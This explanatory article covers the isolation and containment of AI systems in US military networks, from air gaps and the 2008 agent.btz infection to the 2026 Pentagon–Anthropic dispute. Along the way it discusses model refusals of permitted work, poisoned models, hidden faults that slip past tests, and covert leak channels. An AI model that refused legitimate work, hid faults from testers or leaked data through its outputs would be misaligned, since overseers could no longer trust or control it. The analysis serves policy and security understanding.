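# Isolation and containment of AI systems in military research and combat programmes

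## What military AI systems are isolated from, and why

Armed forces isolate an AI system when they limit or cut its connections to other networks, people, data or other AI systems, for example by unplugging a cable. Isolation is one part of containment, the full set of technical and organisational measures that keep a system's effects within agreed bounds. Containment also includes measures that do not isolate the system, such as a rule that two officers must sign before anyone acts on its advice. Militaries isolated computers long before they had AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from that older practice.

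In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to run their AI on US classified networks, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the Department of War (the name President Trump gave the Department of Defense by executive order). The department sorts its computing environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The May agreements cover Level 6, which handles Secret data, and Level 7, a term that Breaking Defense (2026) called semi-official. A network cleared for Secret material is an example of an enclave, a group of computers under one security policy. Separate rules govern what US law calls national security systems, which are government computers that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or classified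 work.

### From the training run to the classified network

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. The finished file is easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough specialised hardware can run it. Developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, compares the model before fine-tuning to "a genius fresh out of college" who has yet to pick a specialism.

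Running a model, unlike training it, does not change its weights, so a model can answer questions about secret documents without storing the secrets in its weights. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) described a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, which Microsoft called the first large language model to run entirely off the internet. It could read files but not learn from them, which Microsoft's William Chappell said would keep the model "clean".

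The documents are usually kept in a library separate from the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how this would work for a hypothetical Iraq analyst. She types a question, software searches a library that holds only the reports she may see, and the model writes an answer from the results. Many such systems then erase the exchange. If the agency instead trained one model on all its documents, her assistant could answer questions about covert sources in China. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now sells this kind of software, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" in that case.

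Pentagon officials were discussing secure environments in which companies could train models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which cited a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The weights of those models would then have to be treated as classified, and copying them to a network not cleared for them would be a data spill.

An air gap often separates a classified network from the rest of the world. Under a government glossary definition reprinted by CISA (2020), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, the two systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. Transferring a new version of a model this way involves a digitally signed package, a fresh security review and a log of everyone who handled it, according to an engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026). Other networks have no true gap and rely on a cross-domain solution, an approved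 device or service that inspects data and passes it between classification levels, or on a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The US has detailed rules for such transfers.

A system's outputs also need to be checked before they leave it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *logical perimeter* in its glossary as extending to everyone who receives the system's output "without a reliable human review". The place where that review happens is commonly called an air gap. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that uses AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If such software ever cleared a model's outputs without a person reading them, the perimeter would, by NIST's definition, extend to every recipient.

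### Four aims under one word

People who ask for an AI system to be "isolated" may want to prevent intrusions, protect secrets, limit the system's own actions, or stop AI systems from influencing one another. The measures for these four aims overlap much less than the use of one word for all of them suggests.

In one hypothetical case, a targeting model on a Secret network reads drone imagery and intelligence reports and gives officers a ranked list of places to strike. Its owners have cut every link between that network and the outside. The Decoder does mention the use of commercial models to analyse targets in Iran.

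Isolation protects well against intruders, because a hacker abroad no longer has a network connection to the model's weights or the list. It protects less against harmful material that the owners bring in themselves, such as a false report that an enemy hoped they would collect, or training data in which someone has planted material to make the model behave as they want (data poisoning).

Disconnecting a military AI system from outside networks also stops secrets from leaving through a network connection, but it does not keep them from users inside the network. If the model has been trained on reports from every theatre, an officer cleared for only one can ask it about the others. The remedy is to keep each theatre's reports in a separate library.

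Isolating a military AI system from outside networks does almost nothing to prevent harm from the system's own actions. The model's list of targets reaches officers over the internal network, as its designers intended. If the model marks a school as a barracks, or if someone has connected its output to the software that assigns drones, the harm requires no outside connection. Narrow permissions, a human decision before each strike and a working off switch would help.

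Cutting a network off from others also does not stop the AI systems inside it from influencing one another. One model might write the summaries that the targeting model reads, and the targeting model could then rely on its mistakes. Even two models on separate networks that have never exchanged data can fail in the same way at the same time if they descend from the same base model or the same data. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the defence against it is to use models with different origins. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has called it a mistake that his department was "solely reliant on one model". His stated worry was that a single supplier might fall behind, but using several suppliers would also reduce shared faults. The White House's June 2026 order on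 AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could work against this. It directs agencies to set up exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", which could put the same model on many separate networks.

A data diode allows data to flow in only one direction, so it can protect a targeting model against leaks or planted reports, but not both. If it only allows data in, secrets cannot leave, but a planted report can still reach the model. Reversing the diode blocks planted reports but allows secrets out.

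### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the underlying difficulty using the example of a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. If the program does its job badly, the customer at least has the bad output as evidence, but if it passes the data to the program's owner, there will generally be no sign of it. The confinement problem is how to let such a program run while making sure that it cannot leak the data.

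Lampson sorted possible leaks into storage that an outsider can read later, covert channels (side effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine) and legitimate channels (outputs the program has to produce). His example of a legitimate channel was the bill, which can encode a message and must be copied to the owner. Strict rules on the bill's format would reduce the message to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take much more. Total isolation, in which the program calls on no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information.

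Lampson proposed conditions that a system might be able to meet. The confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and anything it calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer must also determine what goes into the remaining channels or, more easily, accept some leakage and limit how much those channels can carry. According to a summary that Purdue University uses for teaching, Steven Lipner replied two years later that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but covert ones only at an "unreasonable performance penalty".

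Much of this also applies to a language model on a classified network. The model meets the no-memory condition if its weights are fixed and its operators erase each session, but training it on classified data would break that condition. The rule about calls matters for agents, which are models that operate other software, so every tool an agent can reach must also be confined or trusted.

The analogy fails at the condition on legitimate channels, because a customer can work out a bill in advance and check it, but anyone who could do that with a targeting list would not need the model. Lipner's optimism about legitimate channels therefore doesn't apply here, and the remaining option is to limit how much information each answer can carry. If the targeting model may only name one of 1,024 map squares, each answer carries at most 10 bits, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A page of free prose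 can carry thousands of bits, but it is also far more useful to the officer, and no setting removes the leak while keeping that usefulness. Leaks can also happen without malice, since a helpful summary can include a detail that reveals the source behind it.

### The case for the air gap, and its price

In February 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, published *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), sponsored by the Air Force's AI accelerator. The paper compares air-gapped AI with models that customers use over the internet from a company's own cloud, and argues that air-gapped systems "offer a secure alternative for sensitive environments such as national defense". It says the cloud provider has "complete visibility into client queries" and cites the Samsung source code that leaked through ChatGPT. It also warns of exposed training data, prompt injection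 (text that a model is given as material but follows as an instruction) and hidden biases that could sway decisions.

The argument for isolation is strong on secrecy. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of protected hardware, supports it by listing cloud providers, administrators and fellow tenants among those who could extract information about a model or influence its results. The air gap is at best a partial remedy for the other risks, because any bias in the weights remains when the model is moved onto an isolated network, and any document carried across can contain a hostile instruction.

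The air gap also has drawbacks, and the Pentagon complains most about being left with old models. In its January *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026) said it could not work with models that are "months or years old" and set a target of deploying models within 30 days of their public release. Some isolated sites avoid the wait by running models with publicly downloadable weights, as *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025) describes for federally funded research centres. The research firm Galois tried such models on one of its projects, and its *Privacy vs Power* reported that they strayed from instructions, wrote invalid code and handled images poorly compared with cloud models. The May agreements should reduce this problem because they bring leading commercial models inside the air gap.

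One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a commercial model at home would take four hours on government systems. This is weaker evidence about the effects of air gaps than it seems, because restrictions slow people down with or without one. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, and blamed missing features, including the ability to build agents. That is hard to reconcile with the department's announcement in May that staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there.

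An air gap also delays repairs to the flaws it shields from attackers. Commercial clouds get new AI services and security improvements much earlier than government ones, according to Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), and updates to an air-gapped system must also be carried in by courier and reviewed. The underlying networks may already be in poor condition. In DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), the general in charge of defending them described decades of delayed maintenance. The January strategy treats much of the delay in getting updates to these systems as an obstacle to clear. It creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it directs staff to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour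 matches what people intend.

The drawback of isolation that gets the least attention is the loss of outside scrutiny. Viggh and Tsagaratos count the supplier's visibility as a danger, but it also lets the supplier notice when its model is misbehaving. An air gap may leave the supplier unable to see anything, and it also shuts out the academics, journalists and ordinary customers who find faults in public models. Some of the rules are hidden from the public too, since NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), said the memorandum paid "lip service" to civil liberties.

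### Who writes, who checks, who can stop

Because outsiders can see so little, much depends on who holds power over the system. For any military AI programme, it matters who writes the limits, who checks them, and who can stop the work. These questions matter most under state control, which covers any arrangement by which a government directs an AI programme, from contract terms to binding orders to ownership.

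Limits can come from a legislature, a standards body, the armed forces or a supplier's contract. In the United States, suppliers' role in setting them is shrinking. The January strategy requires "any lawful use" language in the department's contracts for AI services, and Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks after a dispute over such terms. Under NSPM-11, a committee on national security systems and the White House budget director write the policy for AI on those systems.

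Checking is useful only if the checker can get inside the enclave, understands what is there and doesn't answer to the people who want the system fielded. NSPM-11 assigns the drafting of standard test methods to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. White House officials then review the drafts. The drafters may well be the most competent people available, but they also lead organisations that will use the systems.

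NSPM-11 requires that "no commercial entity or adversary" be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that could switch off the targeting model in the middle of a battle would be a weakness, whatever its motives. But the clause also removes a check on the system's use, because it leaves the decision to stop with the government that runs it. The White House does require such systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't specify who must have that ability or who decides when action is needed.

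## The 2008 infection of US classified networks

In October 2008 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, found malicious software called agent.btz on networks that the armed forces kept separate from the internet. The software did not involve AI, but it got in because somebody carried data across the air gap by hand, and new versions of AI models can reach isolated networks in much the same way.

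*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. The malware, Agent.btz, had circulated on the internet for months before it turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. That October, an NSA analyst noticed signals coming from inside the Secret network that the Defense and State departments share. Agent.btz was trying to reach its controller for instructions. It had also infected the network that carries Top Secret intelligence.

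Agent.btz copied itself between computers and the USB flash drives plugged into them. *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), by Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn, was the Pentagon's first public account of the infection. Lynn wrote that it began when someone put an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the program then spread through a network run by Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In a speech that autumn, he added that the person had been moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to the Pentagon news report *Lynn* (Garamone, 2010).

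Other accounts differ on the details. Matishak (2018) placed the laptop in Afghanistan, and officials told Nakashima that the drive had probably picked up the program in an internet café. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first one, so every account is partly a reconstruction.

### The clean-up

The NSA's leaders learned of the breach on Friday, October 24. Analysts worked through the night on a way to answer the malware's signals with an order to shut itself down. They feared disrupting software that commanders in the field relied on, so the next afternoon they drove a server to the agency that runs the military's long-distance networks and tested the idea there successfully.

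Shutting the program down did not remove it. In an operation the military called Buckshot Yankee, staff had to take infected computers offline one at a time, clean them and reformat their hard drives. They also had no list of the computers on the networks. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that General Kevin Chilton, whose Strategic Command oversaw the defence of the networks, asked how many computers were on them and "couldn't get an answer in over a month". An Air Force general who had helped to set up Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for network defence, remembered the same problem at a 2024 panel covered in MeriTalk's *Four Horsemen Reflect on Creation of CYBERCOM*.

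Shachtman reported that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. Matishak gave roughly the same figure eight years later, possibly from the same source, and Lynn's article gave none. Nakashima reported that new infections died down in early 2009. Shachtman's and Nakashima's accounts can both be true, in which case most of the 14 months was spent removing existing infections.

Strategic Command banned flash drives in November 2008 and replaced the ban with a policy of limited use about 15 months later, on February 12, 2010, according to *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010).

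Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that agent.btz ever reached its controller or delivered a secret document, but one officer told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the program had taken and whether any got out. The classified networks had only "the thinnest of connections" to the internet, as Shachtman pointed out, so a program inside them had great difficulty communicating with anyone outside. This isolation probably prevented secrets from leaking, although it had not prevented the infection.

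### The dispute over who made it

Lynn blamed an unnamed foreign intelligence agency. Many US officials suspected Russian intelligence, and Russia called the allegation "groundless". Some of the officers who removed the worm doubted that any government was responsible. Agent.btz was a variant of a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007. Shachtman asked why a spy service would use something so feeble. Some former officials thought Russian criminals might have written it to collect anything they could sell.

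Later technical work did not settle the question. In Securelist's *Agent.btz*, the Russian security firm Kaspersky found overlaps between the worm and Turla, a set of spying tools that other analysts had linked to Russian intelligence. Kaspersky judged the overlaps insufficient to show a common origin, partly because the shared details had been public since 2008. It also counted infections in 107 countries in 2013, with the most in Russia. This spread is consistent with an untargeted worm, but a spy service could also have released a worm widely and waited for it to reach something valuable.

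An accidental infection would arguably be more worrying for the design of air gaps than a deliberate attack on Central Command by spies, because it would mean that common malware, rather than a determined enemy, had got into the Top Secret network. Lynn made a similar point when Shachtman pressed him. He agreed that agent.btz wasn't "the most capable threat" and said that a compromise by something so weak showed the need for a new approach.

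### Why people carried data across the gap

Armies have to bring outside data into their classified networks. Intelligence staff need maps, imagery and news, and the computers need software updates. In Iraq and Afghanistan, much of this moved on flash drives. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported in November 2008 that officers kept the drives "loaded with crucial information on lanyards around their necks". Officers also used them to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. Nakashima wrote that the ban on flash drives was the operation's most controversial order because so many officers in the field depended on them.

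Carrying data across the air gap on removable drives was ordinary work, although using one of those drives at an internet café, if that happened, was careless. An air gap removes the risk of a network connection and concentrates the remaining risk at the points where people move data across. In 2008 there were thousands of these points, one for every drive that people carried, and nobody was monitoring them.

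The 2010 order tried to limit flash drives by making them a last resort, to be used only when no authorised network could do the job, according to FCW's *DOD details strict flash drive rules* (2010). Commanders had to appoint people to approve their use. The drives had to be government property and listed on an inventory, and units in the war zones received kits with hardware and software to scan and filter the contents. Auditors would check users and drives at random. The admiral who announced the change expected some commands not to return to flash drives, since their staff had found other ways to move data during the ban.

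The new controls were much better suited to keeping programs out than to stopping people from taking secrets. Nakashima noted that they did not prevent the transfer of huge quantities of classified material to WikiLeaks, for which the government charged an Army intelligence analyst.

### How a controlled transfer works now

Procedures vary between networks, and some of the rules are secret. In a simplified example, a supply officer wants to move a manufacturer's parts catalogue from an unclassified computer to a Secret network.

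1. She submits a request that names the file, its destination and the reason for moving it, and somebody else approves it.
2. Software checks the format. If the file is supposed to be a spreadsheet, it must follow the published rules for spreadsheets, and the system rejects anything it can't recognise. A scan for known malicious programs usually happens at about this point.
3. A filter examines the contents. On the way in, it strips out anything that could run as a program, often by building a clean copy of the document and discarding the original. On the way out, it looks for classification markings and forbidden words.
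4. A trained reviewer opens the file and reads it. Routine feeds in a rigid format, such as aircraft positions, can skip this step because the software can check every field.
5. The file crosses through a data diode or a similar one-way device. Some sites use a disc instead and never take it back to the other side.
6. The system logs who asked, who approved and what crossed, along with a digital fingerprint of the file, which is a short code that changes if the file does.

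Several of these steps would have helped in 2008. A malware scan might have detected the variant of a worm that security firms already knew. A log could have saved investigators from searching through thousands of drives.

The procedure only helps if people use it. If approval takes three days and the convoy leaves tomorrow, the officer has the same reason to use a flash drive as her predecessors did. The speed of the official route therefore affects security, and if an organisation treats it only as a matter of convenience, people will probably find unofficial routes.

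### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), on June 12, a week after NSPM-11, the order on AI. It covers all national security systems, whether or not they run AI. It makes the director of the NSA "National Manager" for these systems and re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, whose directives bind every agency that owns or operates one.

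Under the memorandum, the NSA director sets requirements for cross-domain solutions through the committee, develops better standards for them and tests products before approval. None of this work has a deadline, although it is the part most directly relevant to the transfer point.

Agencies must also keep an inventory of their national security systems and update it every year, which addresses Chilton's problem directly. In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, said many agencies still have incomplete inventories. The required minimum is only a count of systems, so an agency could meet it without knowing which AI models it runs or which version is on which network.

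The strongest power in NSPM-12 is the emergency directive. If the NSA director knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat, or has intelligence that an adversary can attack and intends to, the director can order an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating a system, including one that a company runs for the government. The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) advised contractors that such an order could require changes at short notice and without their consent. The same would presumably apply to an AI supplier that operates its model on a classified network.

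Another clause could limit this power by providing that "no implementation measures shall impede" military or intelligence activities. The 2008 ban on flash drives did impede them. It is unclear whether an emergency directive counts as an implementation measure, but if it does, a commander could cite the clause against a similar ban.

Incident reporting is to change in stages. The NSA director had 60 days, until August 11, to recommend new standards, including how serious an incident must be before an agency has to report it. The committee then has 60 days to update its policies, and agencies get another 60 to update theirs. If everyone uses the full time, the last stage ends on December 9, 2026. (The National Law Review gives August 11 as the date for the agencies, but that is the deadline for the first stage.)

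Other deadlines have passed. The committee had until July 12 to revise its operating procedures and until September 10 to review all its policies. By October 10 it had to ask the cloud companies that host classified systems for recommended secure settings. It is not publicly clear which of these deadlines it has met. The National Law Review's August 4 summary lists the July deadline but not whether the committee met it, and some of the committee's guidance goes out on classified networks, which outsiders can't access. Baidwan wanted the agency to explain, for every missed deadline, what risk it had accepted and who had accepted it, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

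### When the file is an AI model

A cross-domain filter works well on a parts catalogue because people know what a catalogue should contain. An AI model is much larger and much harder to interpret. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A link that carries a billion bits a second could transfer it in about four and a half hours, but a person could not feasibly review it. Two terabytes is as much data as roughly 670 million pages of text, which would take more than 1,200 years to read at a page a minute without stopping. The reviewer would also learn nothing, because a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

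Some of the checks also work on a model file. Software can confirm that the file contains only numbers, in the expected quantity and arrangement, with no program hidden among them. It can also compare the file's digital fingerprint and signature with the supplier's to check that nobody altered the model in transit. These checks would stop something like agent.btz from entering with the model.

None of them shows how the model will behave. A valid signature proves that the file came from the supplier, but the government still has to trust whatever happened before the supplier signed it. A model trained on poisoned data, for example, could still carry a valid signature. Lynn raised a version of this problem in 2010, when he warned that someone could insert rogue code into software during development and that tampering in chip factories was "almost impossible to detect". *Trump memo pushes national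 security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 directs agencies to guard advanced models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. That should make deliberate tampering harder, but it won't reveal faults the developer introduced by accident.

Rebuilding the file, which is useful for documents, doesn't help much with models either. Engineers can convert a model to another format or round its numbers, but they do this because the model behaves almost the same afterwards, so a hidden fault would probably survive.

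The remaining option is to run the model in a quarantined enclave and test it before release. This is better than inspecting the file, but it covers only the situations the testers think of, and the Pentagon's 30-day deployment target leaves little time for it. If each of the eight companies with classified-network agreements released a model every two months, staff would have to test 48 a year. Like the officers who used flash drives, they would have good reasons to hurry.

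Moving a model out of a classified network is even harder. A filter can search an outgoing report for the word "Secret" or the name of an agent. If someone has fine-tuned a model on that report, the name may not appear as text anywhere in the model's file, yet the model might produce it in reply to the right question. No reviewer can certify that two terabytes of weights are free of secrets, so it is safest to keep them on the classified network.

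## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

A government that installs a commercial model on a classified network has to trust the company that trained it. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared that it no longer trusted Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on its classified systems, and spent the following months replacing Claude with other companies' models. The lawsuits over that decision revealed much about what an AI company can see, change or switch off once its model is on a classified network. The company can do much less than the Pentagon first claimed, but it keeps one important kind of influence.

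### How Claude got there

Most of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. US intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security users. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

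Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude against misuse in several ways, and isolation weakens some of them much more than others. Training shapes what the model will and won't do, and its effects remain when the weights are moved to an isolated network. Anthropic also runs software that monitors commercial conversations in real time and can intervene. On Claude Gov, the equivalent software records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

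Finally, customers agree to a usage policy. Anthropic had relaxed the Pentagon's version to permit foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The company could not enforce the policy technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Isolation had already removed most of Anthropic's ability to police Claude, so the company relied largely on the Pentagon's promise to comply.

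### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The argument began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, an unclassified system. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

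Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He objected to autonomous warfare on practical grounds, because Claude wasn't reliable enough given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. If he was right, some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent could be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not have satisfied him.

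Michael objected both to the limits and to how exceptions would work. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later ruling, cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

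Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

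At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic must keep serving the department for up to six months. He made the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

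A supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a company from its sensitive systems. Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, one originally passed in 2010 and the other in 2018, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

### What the maker can still do

Michael set out the technical case in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the result. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

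Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said a deployed model is a fixed file that does not learn or decay. Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor and has no connection to it afterwards. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model, and the customer must install that in place of the old one. The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its argument over the following months.

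| Power over a model in an enclave | Anthropic's account | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| See what users type | None; it cannot see the risk scores either | Offered no evidence to the contrary |
| Alter the running model | None; the weights are fixed | Claimed this in March, then dropped it |
| Shut the model down | None | Claimed this in March, then dropped it |
| Shape the next version | Yes, but the department tests it and decides whether to install it | Became the main argument: Anthropic might "poison" an update |
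| Limit what the model is used for | Only by contract | Called the limits an "operational veto" |

The government quickly changed its argument. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Isolation seems to have worked, since Anthropic couldn't reach Claude once it was inside the enclave.

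An isolated network doesn't protect the Pentagon from choices Anthropic made before delivering the model. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusals came from the model itself and didn't require anyone at Anthropic to be watching, so a targeting officer on an isolated network could encounter them too. Anthropic could also, in principle, train a model to behave badly in a situation that the Pentagon's testers would be unlikely to try.

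The tests are the main defence against this. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the department and the cloud companies, without Anthropic's supervision, give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Lin gave weight to the government's lack of evidence that these tests were inadequate. This is a better answer to the legal question than to the technical one, since no set of prompts covers everything, and a company that wanted to hide a fault would know roughly what testers look for. But any supplier could hide a fault this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on whether it trusted the company.

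### Two courts, two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions" on a contract. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials believed their own account of the danger, citing Michael's email and news reports that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

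The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

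As Bot Mutiny explains, the 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that no bad motive was necessary, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

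This is the strongest point in the government's favour, because cutting the connection to Anthropic protects only the copy of the model already installed. Lin answered that the department decides when to install the next model, so a future version posed no urgent danger. She was right about that, but a department that refused updates would soon be using an old model, which is unacceptable under the Pentagon's own strategy. The 30-day deployment target makes the problem worse, because the department has to rely on the maker's good faith each time it installs a new model.

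Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law uses "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered only deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on a product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. On free speech, the judges looked at much the same events but disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it acted because Anthropic had criticised it, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

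On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands.

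### The replacements and their terms

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was done and that the rest would be finished by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence software that Palantir supplies, had moved months earlier. Michael didn't say what the percentage measured, and it is unclear whether the rest was finished on time. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the removal in early March and set a 180-day deadline, which passed at the start of September. By then, Lin's preliminary injunction had blocked part of the legal basis for the removal.

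The replacement suppliers have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause that the January strategy requires in AI contracts. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said publicly that it had accepted all lawful purposes, but that its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and behind safety software that OpenAI would operate itself. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which a news site later published.

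A model confined to cloud servers can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link. But the restriction doesn't limit where the model's answers go, so the model can still produce a list of targets that other software passes to a weapon. Cloud companies also run data centres that are cut off from the public internet, so a model in the cloud isn't necessarily connected to it.

By OpenAI's account, its arrangement would give it more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic had written limits but no way to enforce them. OpenAI's contract permits broader use, but the company would keep some control over software that sits between the user and the model. How much that control matters in practice depends on details that are not public, such as whether the software can block a request on a classified network and whether OpenAI's staff can see when it does.

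### NSPM-11

On June 5, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump turned the Pentagon's complaint into a rule for every supplier. The White House's order *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026) bars suppliers from being able to disable, alter or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, and agencies must enforce the ban "through contractual clauses or other means". The wording doesn't make clear whether government approval would allow all of these powers or only the power to alter the system. On the stricter reading, an agency couldn't let a supplier hold an emergency off switch even if the agency wanted one.

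According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not rebut, Claude Gov already met most of this standard. The company couldn't disable or change a model in use, and the department tested and approved each new version before it was installed. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the rule if its safety software can block requests, because blocking a request prevents use. The department could approve the software in advance, but it would then be accepting some of the supplier control that it refused to give Anthropic in writing.

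Trained refusals raise a similar difficulty. A supplier that trains a model not to help with some lawful task has arguably prevented that use without touching the deployed system. NSPM-11 also requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. Together these clauses would give agencies grounds to demand models with fewer refusals, or the means to remove them.

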